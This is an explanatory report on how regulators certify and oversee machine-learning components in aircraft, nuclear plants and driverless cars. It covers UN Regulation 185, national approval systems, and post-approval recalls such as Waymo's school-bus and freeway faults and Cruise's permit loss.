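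Collins chose this function because little could go wrong. It is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms. The project supports that conclusion for simple advisory functions, but it doesn't show that the same evidence would be enough to certify a network that controls the aircraft.

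EASA's roadmap anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's gives no dates (Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). Manufacturers fear having to certify the same network twice with different evidence. In June 2026 the agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

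### What reactor regulators have said

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and America's NRC wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability" of a learned component inside a larger system. The agencies announced the paper on 5 September 2024, according to a briefing from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of an AI system doesn't bind the others.

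Engineers can't take credit for a learned component in a probabilistic risk assessment unless they have a failure probability for it. Suppose a plant needs a protective action once a year and may miss it once in 10,000 years. If a conventional system and an independent AI backup each failed once in 100 times, together they would meet the target. But if nobody can justify the AI's figure, the engineer has to assume that the AI always fails, and the conventional system alone can fail no more than once in 10,000 times.

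The regulators' sentence is too strong if taken literally. If a frozen network handles 300 representative test cases without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. But the regulators' conclusion is reasonable for a safety function in a reactor, because it is difficult to show that the test cases represent everything the plant might do, including accidents that have never happened. The regulators also warn that past results can quickly become obsolete if an AI system keeps changing.

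They recommend relying on the design of the whole system for safety. Conventional equipment can restrict an AI's outputs to a safe range, and independent layers of protection can protect against its failures. They also advise using the simplest suitable technology, which sometimes means not using AI. Reactor operators can memorize the logic of a conventional protection circuit and notice when it malfunctions, which they can't do with a neural network.

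The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. If a failure could seriously affect safety but people have time to check the output, as when AI helps to design a safety system, the operator needs a robust checking process. If people don't have time, as when AI controls or protects the reactor, either the AI has to work or something more reliable has to limit the damage. For some functions, the regulators think a failure would be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

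Even a use of AI that seems minor can affect safety. In one of the paper's examples, AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine, which then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each time, the reactor may have to shut down too. If the protection system fails once in 10,000 shutdowns, going from one shutdown a year to five raises the expected failures from one in 10,000 years to one in 2,000, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

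The regulators suggest that AI could handle hazardous material in a sealed glove box, where reducing workers' radiation doses may justify the small risk of damaging the box.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2026 findings

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, has continued this work through a project called RegLab, which lets regulators, plant operators and developers examine a technology before anyone deploys it. Participants wrote a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. About 30 of them discussed the case in Toronto in October 2025 (OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*).

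OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, published in 2026, describes benefits such as earlier detection of problems, but concludes that explaining an AI's output is not enough to justify its use where the safety consequences are high. An explanation can help an engineer find a mistake, but it doesn't show how often mistakes happen. The project's participants still wanted several independent layers of protection and good evidence about the data.

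Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes some proposed safeguards. A physics model or a set of fixed rules could check the AI's output, and tight limits could stop the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained for. Participants were especially cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, because that would mean relying on the AI's judgement to reduce the safety margin.

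The report recommends new working groups to develop standards for verifying and validating AI, so the gap that the three regulators described in 2024 remains. The NEA is also preparing a broader joint project, AIxpertise, and 67 representatives of 45 organisations attended its planning workshop in January 2026 (OECD NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project*).

### How far each industry goes

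| Industry | Typical or most advanced use of learned components | Limit in standards or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Driving robotaxis with nobody at the wheel | No upper limit on how critical the function may be |
| Aircraft | Advising pilots, for example on cruising altitude | Level C in the draft standard; EASA initially excludes levels A and B |
| Reactors | Mainly maintenance and monitoring, with little experience in safety functions | No AI-specific limit, but regulators expect other systems to cover serious failures |

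Standards for AI are most developed for cars, partly because a driverless car would hardly work without learned components. A reactor's protection system can compare a temperature or pressure with a fixed limit, and adding a neural network would only make the system harder to analyse.

Human drivers kill people every day, so an imperfect self-driving car can still be an improvement. Airliners and reactors already have very low accident rates, and a new component could easily make them worse. Robotaxi companies can also measure crash rates after months of driving, whereas a reactor operator can't wait for accidents to show whether a new component works.

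Aviation standards are much stricter than those for cars. On aviation's severity scale, a failure that could kill one pedestrian would rank as hazardous, or level B. The network that determines whether a robotaxi needs to brake for someone would therefore be too critical to be covered by the machine learning standard that SAE and EUROCAE are about to publish.

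## How driverless vehicles are approved

The five car standards are mostly voluntary, and following them all does not give a company the right to put a driverless car on the road. Separate laws govern who may sell such a car or run it as a taxi. Some countries require an authority to approve the car before it is sold. Others let the manufacturer declare that its vehicles meet the rules, and step in later if the vehicles prove unsafe.

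### Approval before sale and recall afterwards

Europe and Japan use type approval, which means approval before sale. Under the 1958 Agreement, a treaty published by the United Nations (1959), one country's authority does the required checks and declares that a type of vehicle or part conforms to a UN regulation. The manufacturer must then build every later vehicle or part to match the approved type. Other countries that apply the regulation accept the certificate, so a headlamp approved in the Netherlands needs no second approval in Japan.

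The United States uses self-certification, which means that manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, as *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, explains. These standards are binding rules on things like brakes and airbags. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, tests some vehicles after they go on sale and can order a recall if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect.

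This works fairly well for brakes, because the standard sets a stopping distance that anyone can measure. But no federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) must drive. A company can therefore add an ADS to an ordinary car that already complies without federal approval of the driving software, although a state may set its own conditions. The company decides when the software is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle et al., 2025) proposes criteria for that decision, based on Waymo's experience.

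Under type approval, the same car could not be sold until an authority outside the company had examined it. But the authority examines only one version, and the developer may retrain the network a few weeks later.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for driverless vehicles, with much the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement and leads to a certificate that other members recognise. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China, and serves as a template for national law. The United States, China, Japan and Europe all voted in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

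### What a manufacturer has to show

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation's safety criterion requires an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi carrying passengers around a city centre at up to 50 km/h. The company first describes the operational design domain (ODD), including the area, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users it expects. A car designed only for dry roads must recognize when snow starts and respond safely, but the company does not have to show that the car can drive in snow.

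The authority then audits the company's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find hazards, decide on releases and learn from incidents. These must cover the ADS from development to use on the road. An authority can't recheck thousands of engineering decisions, so it checks whether the company has a reliable way of making them. Uber's test programme in Tempe would probably have failed such an audit, because the company rarely looked at the camera recordings of its operators. But passing the audit doesn't show that a particular car is safe.

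For the car itself, the company submits results from simulation, track tests and road tests, along with evidence that its simulator is credible. It organizes this evidence in a safety case, which must address broad requirements. Sidley quotes the draft of GTR 26 as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The automated driving system (ADS) must also respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, and try to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. The requirements include no numerical limits on how often it may fall short.

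The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests, and can run its own confirmatory tests. These checks are too few to measure rare failures, but they help check the manufacturer's evidence. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will stop 3 metres short of a dummy, and on the track it stops 1 metre short. The car has passed, but the authority now has reason to doubt every simulated test it passed by less than 2 metres.

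If the authority is satisfied, it issues the certificate, but the company's duties continue. Each vehicle needs a data recorder for automated driving. The company must monitor its fleet, investigate problems, report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*) and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. These duties matter a great deal because the system has few fixed tests, so use on the road is the first large independent check on the manufacturer's claims.

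### When and where Regulation 185 applies

The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members of the 1958 Agreement object. They have six months to do so under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July 2026. That level of objection is unlikely after such broad support in the June vote, but no company can obtain an approval under the regulation before it takes effect. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, published after the vote, UN News expected the regulation to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

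From that date it will apply in every member country that has neither objected nor opted out. The members include the EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States, China and Canada are not members, so only GTR 26 is relevant to them.

Some members, such as Australia, accept type approvals but do not issue them. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's expertise would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A country may therefore have to recognise the approval of a robotaxi that its own staff would struggle to assess.

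Even with the certificate, a car may drive without a human only where national traffic law allows it. WP.29 did remove one obstacle in June by amending about 90 older regulations so that vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals can comply with them.

GTR 26 has no direct legal force. Under the 1998 agreement, each member is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A member that decides it can't must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Members may keep stricter rules.

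### Argument and audit instead of pass marks

The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. One reason is that any list of tests covers only a small part of driving. Tests that suit one vehicle may also be irrelevant to another. For example, a motorway cut-in test is little use for assessing a shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h.

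The reason was probably also diplomatic, since governments with very different legal systems could agree on the form of an argument more easily than on an acceptable number of deaths. The American licensing officials' association, AAMVA (2026), also supported the draft's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

Commenting on a draft regulation with the same "competent and careful" standard, William Wallace of the American consumer group Consumer Reports wrote that the comparison needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria" (Collision Repair Mag). The UN's draft guidance does not include such criteria, and it does not treat any one way of applying the standard as better than another, according to UNECE.

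This flexibility could cause trouble once countries accept one another's certificates. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, so a manufacturer has an incentive to apply to the more lenient one. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, argue that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to know what to expect of one another. Regulation 185 gives these groups a shared vocabulary, but they do not yet agree on what the terms mean.

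Wallace has a strong point about measurable criteria, but fixed tests alone would be worse than the present approach, because a car could pass them all and still fail when it first met an overturned lorry. It would be better to use fixed tests as a minimum and also require a safety case. The EU already does this, and its fixed tests include track tests for cut-ins and other manoeuvres.

Part of the problem is the drafting. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Britain circulated a list in September 2026 of mismatches between the regulation's requirements and its section on assessment. Some requirements have no matching assessment, and some assessments check for things the regulation doesn't require. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or delete it. The WP.29 guidance might help authorities in the meantime, but its adoption is planned for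 March 2027, about six weeks after the regulation takes effect.

### Single-network driving systems and other open questions

In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper on "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In Japan's view, these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is hard to reproduce their behaviour, find the cause of an accident or see how they reach a decision.

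These problems affect the safety case. In a car with separate components, engineers can support the claim "it detects pedestrians at 40 metres" with one set of tests and "it gives way to pedestrians it has detected" with another. A single network may never produce a list of detected pedestrians. Engineers can still test whether the whole car gives way, but when it doesn't, they may be unable to tell whether it missed the person or misjudged where the person was going. Developers can train the network to also output what it detects, but its driving may not depend on that information.

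Japan proposed to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need special requirements, and only then consider amendments. Until any amendments are made, makers of end-to-end systems must meet the same general requirements as other manufacturers.

The Netherlands made a more definite proposal the same month. Manufacturers would run an "AI management system" covering training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would regulate AI through these procedures, without special tests for AI products or a new approval for each model update. This would suit companies that retrain often, but authorities would also have to rely on audits for retraining, and even a sound procedure may fail to detect that the new version has lost an ability.

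Several other questions are open:

- **Remote support.** Britain distinguishes between disabling a car remotely, watching over a fleet, advising a car that is still driving itself, and driving it from a distance. The working group has yet to agree on definitions, or on what the car must do when the help it expects doesn't arrive.
- **Suppliers.** An authority could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the assessment for every model that uses it. But a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who is responsible after a crash.
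- **Animals.** Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, asked for animals to count as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records, they postponed the question, noting that the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians.

A new working group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. By then, authorities may have been issuing approvals for two years.

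### China, the EU and Britain

China has written more specific rules. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative had told the UN working party that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

If the user of a Level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the user can't reactivate the system until the car has been restarted. An assessor can check all these requirements on a track, but the checks won't show whether the car chose the right moment to stop.

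China's industry ministry decides which vehicle models may enter the market. In December 2025 it gave its first approvals for Level 3 cars, limited to certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Robotaxi companies also need permits from the cities where they operate.

The EU has had its own type approval for driverless vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as adopted, covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, vehicles that follow a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. A car with a driver's seat may switch between human and automated driving only while stationary. Cars that switch while moving come under UN Regulation 157 on lane keeping. The Commission amended the 2022 rules in March 2026.

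The EU defines "unreasonable risk" more concretely than the UN does. A vehicle's risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. For a robotaxi, the natural comparison is a human-driven taxi on the same streets. Regulators could in principle use crash records to check whether a vehicle meets the EU standard, which they couldn't do with the UN's. But the EU standard may be lower, because the human drivers in the comparison include careless ones.

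The 2022 rules also limit what remote staff can do. Staff may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes. After an emergency stop, they may ask the car to move to a nearby place at no more than 6 km/h, but the car must do the driving. Member states still control where driverless vehicles operate. In Germany, for example, a company needs approval for its operating area as well as for the vehicle.

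Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation on top of type approval. The transport secretary must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, judged against published safety principles. Those principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If a vehicle can travel without anyone ready to take over, its operator also needs a licence.

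The Act also makes a person sitting in the driver's seat generally immune from prosecution for driving offences, such as going through a red light, while an authorised system drives. This is fair to the person, but penalties for bad driving then have to be effective against the company. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services available earlier.

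### The United States

American companies need federal permission mainly when a vehicle's design breaks an existing standard. A robotaxi without manual controls may break several standards written for human drivers. One requires a display of the gear position, others cover wiping and defrosting the windscreen, and another requires a tyre placard on the "driver's side". Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to these standards and to the brake standard.

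Until such changes take effect, manufacturers can apply for an exemption. An exemption to sell or commercially deploy a vehicle requires one of four legal grounds, such as showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. The law limits most of these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. A simpler exemption covers research and demonstrations, and NHTSA issued it for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025. Vehicles built in the United States have also qualified since April 2025.

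NHTSA used to attach one fixed set of conditions to a commercial exemption. It now issues an initial "operational authorization", which it can revise as the system changes. A company might begin with a small, low-speed service in one district and later ask to expand. Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, received the first exemption for the robotaxi market, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

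This is close to approval before use, but whether a company needs it depends on the vehicle's equipment. Two robotaxis could run identical software, and only the one without a steering wheel would need NHTSA's permission. That makes little sense as a safety rule, since passengers in the back seat can't use the steering wheel.

A federal standard for driving performance could close the gap, and NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had started work on one. By law, the standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective tests. GTR 26 doesn't meet those requirements, so Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy it into federal rules, despite having voted for it. NHTSA will instead have to find measurable tests of good driving, which the UN's drafters largely avoided doing. On 30 July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million project with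 an SAE consortium to help develop performance standards.

NHTSA is also replacing its voluntary guidance from 2017. It plans to publish drafts one chapter at a time and combine them later, according to *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving*. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety management, safety cases and remote assistance, so the guidance may bring much of the UN approach to the United States without making it compulsory.

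Congress could change the system faster. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. Another bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act of 2025, would set federal rules for driverless lorries.

For now, states exercise most of the control over driverless vehicles before deployment. In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy. It must certify that it has tested the vehicles in their intended conditions, show that they can come to a safe stop, and carry at least $5 million in insurance. To charge passengers for rides, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Texas requires less. A 2025 law requires commercial driverless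 operators to get state authorisation, but this rests mainly on the company's own statements that its vehicles meet the legal requirements.

### Who decides and who can withdraw permission

| System | Who decides | Main evidence | Who may withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The approval authority in the member country where the manufacturer applies | Audit, safety case, manufacturer's tests and confirmatory tests | The authority that granted approval; other members can bar dangerous vehicles from their territory |
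| EU | A national approval authority; member states control where vehicles operate | Safety documentation, audit, simulation and prescribed scenario tests | The approval authority; national authorities can also restrict operation |
| Britain | The transport secretary, after type approval | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally, and that a suitable company is responsible for it | The transport secretary |
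| China | The industry ministry; cities for robotaxi services | Compliance with GB 44721-2026 for new types from July 2027 | The ministry for the model; cities for their own permits |
| United States, federal | The manufacturer; NHTSA for exemptions | Self-certification, or an exemption application | NHTSA can order a recall or end an exemption |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles; the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Company certifications, testing history, insurance and a passenger safety plan | Each agency for its own permits |

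## Incident reports, recalls and software updates after approval

An authority can withdraw permission only if it finds out that something has gone wrong. Checks have to continue after approval because the software and the roads it drives on keep changing, and because some faults are too rare for affordable tests to find. A fault that appears once in 5 million miles would probably not show up in a million miles of road testing, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter it about every nine days.

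After approval, safety depends on a cycle. The car records an event, the company reports it, and engineers or investigators look for the cause. Developers change the software, test the change and update the fleet. Then someone has to measure whether such events have become rarer.

### What companies have to report

In the United States, a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Since June 2025 they have had five days to report the more serious ones, and they report most others monthly. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, filed the required report five days later and said the child's injuries were minor. NHTSA opened an investigation.

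Each report gives the car's speed, whether the automated system was on, any injuries and a short account. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one about a December 2025 collision in Austin in which a Waymo car was stopped at a red light. The public version leaves out the exact day and the street names, which makes it harder for outsiders to match such reports with police records.

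The order covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In October 2025, media reports, not a company filing, prompted NHTSA to open its first investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses. The agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

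Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. The state also tightened its oversight and enforcement rules in April, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

### How Cruise lost its permits

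Reporting rules also depend on companies telling regulators everything that matters. In the San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and Cruise staff knew this by the next morning. They met regulators that day and tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to review the episode found that a poor internet connection had kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

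California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash, and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

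Cruise could fix the manoeuvre with a software update, but regulators' trust was harder to restore because they get most of their evidence about a driverless car from the company that runs it.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's first school-bus recall shows how an update can create a fault. A long-standing feature makes its cars move on if they are blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo described these events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

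| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it; Waymo's own monitoring detects this |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | After testing the fix, Waymo installs it in stages on all 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
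| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Every car already had the fix three weeks before Waymo filed the recall, which shows that a software recall may not require a trip to a garage.

By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 passes and asked Waymo to stop driving at certain times. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall.

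Cars kept passing school buses after the update, at least once for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A better prediction model wouldn't have prevented this, because the car acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

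On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

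A count of incidents can't show on its own whether the fix worked, even though this one looks bad. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the rest of the school year lasted about 25 school weeks. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost half. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because the fleet was growing. Still, Waymo meant the update to stop the behaviour, so halving the rate would be a poor result. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period and the cause of each pass.

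### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced some operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognize the construction or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

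Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Its update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in one of these zones. Waymo resumed driverless freeway driving on 25 June, before the last cars received the update on 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. NHTSA required eight quarterly progress reports on the recall, followed by three annual ones.

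The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next filing (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo issued an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

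The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 and a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to 5 November, so it may be separate from the three entries that Rivers dates to 9 November.

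Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California restriction will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal but then lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

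| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on while a school bus is still stopped | Update finished in November 2025; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows but may not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | At first, limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones | Update finished in June; similar events from October |
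| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving stopped; no software remedy yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandles police directing traffic | Update finished on 6 November |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives the figures for flooded lanes. The vehicle counts rise because the fleet is growing and nearly every car runs the same software. The shared software also explains how seven cars could make the same mistake on one day, which would be strange for seven unconnected human drivers.

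### Why injuries stayed low

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, but a serious fault can have almost no effect on injury statistics because most traffic violations don't hurt anyone. Waymo received 12 citations for illegally passing school buses within seven weeks, when its fleet drove about 14 million miles. At its usual rate, the fleet would have had nine or ten injury crashes over that distance. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, those 12 passes would add an expected 0.012 crashes, far too few to notice.

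Waymo points out in its filing that a car passing a school bus could still detect a child and brake. This reduces the danger, but the car may not have enough room to stop if a child steps out from behind the bus.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, so it couldn't have revealed the construction-zone problem. Regulators can therefore reasonably ban a company from one type of road even if its overall record is good. California's restriction keeps the cars off freeways but allows them on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is much stronger.

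### How much evidence survives an update

Evidence gathered before a fix still counts only as far as the new version behaves like the old one. To find out how far that is, developers can run both versions on the same recorded driving and look for situations where they would act differently. Then

new crash rate ≤ old crash rate + rate of new crashes in situations where the versions differ

Suppose the versions differ in an important way once every 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times per million miles. If fewer than one difference in 10,000 leads to an injury crash, the update adds at most 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's current 0.67. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulated differences without such a crash. The recordings would also have to resemble future driving, and the simulator would have to predict correctly what happens after the new version departs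 from the recording.

Regression testing is a simpler check that reruns earlier tests on the new version. Developers should compare results case by case, because a lower total can include new failures. If the old version failed 20 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 18, the update may have fixed ten failures and introduced eight, any of which could be worse than all the old ones.

Passing every test doesn't rule out a new fault. A fault that affects one situation in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios. Waymo's August 2025 release presumably passed its regression tests despite containing the school-bus fault. Catching that fault would have required a test in which the new software classified the car as blocking a stopped bus, and nobody had a reason to look for that combination.

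### Frozen models, change plans and re-approval

Regulators could require companies to freeze the approved model. This would keep the earlier evidence valid, but it would also stop companies from fixing known faults. Waymo finished updating its fleet eight weeks after the first known school-bus event, and a freeze would have blocked that update.

Regulators could examine and approve each new software version before the public is exposed to it, but a review lasting several months would delay urgent fixes and encourage companies to save up many changes for one large release. If that release caused a problem, engineers would have more changes to search through. UN Regulation 156 is narrower. It requires carmakers to have a process for identifying updates that affect an existing approval, and to go back to the approval authority about those updates.

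Under a pre-approved change plan, the authority agrees in advance which changes a company may make and which tests each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. A plan for a robotaxi might allow retraining on new data within the same operational design domain (ODD) but require a new review before the car uses freeways. Under the Dutch proposal to regulate AI through company procedures, regulators would similarly not have to re-approve every model update.

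Change plans are probably the best of these options for software that changes every few weeks, though urgent fixes that restrict what the car may do should be exempt. But a change to the prediction software, like the one that caused the school-bus fault, could easily have fallen within such a plan. The plan should also require a gradual release and specify which results would make the company return to the old version.

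### Leading indicators

Crashes are too rare to guide the gradual release of a software update. A Waymo car drives about 900 miles a week, so 100 cars with new software would drive 90,000 miles a week. At the fleet's usual rate, they would have one injury crash every four months. Even if the update doubled that rate, the company would wait about two months for the first crash.

Leading indicators are measurements of events that tend to come before crashes, such as near misses and hard braking. If 100 cars drive a total of 90,000 miles a week and brake hard once every 1,000 miles, they do so 90 times a week, and a doubling would be obvious within days. An indicator is useful only if it tracks the risk of a crash. Hard braking may not track it if a new software version brakes hard more often because it has become more cautious.

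In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two indicators to the UN working group, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. The data came from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One indicator was distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead. The other was time-to-collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 4 seconds.

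Researchers scored each indicator by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832.

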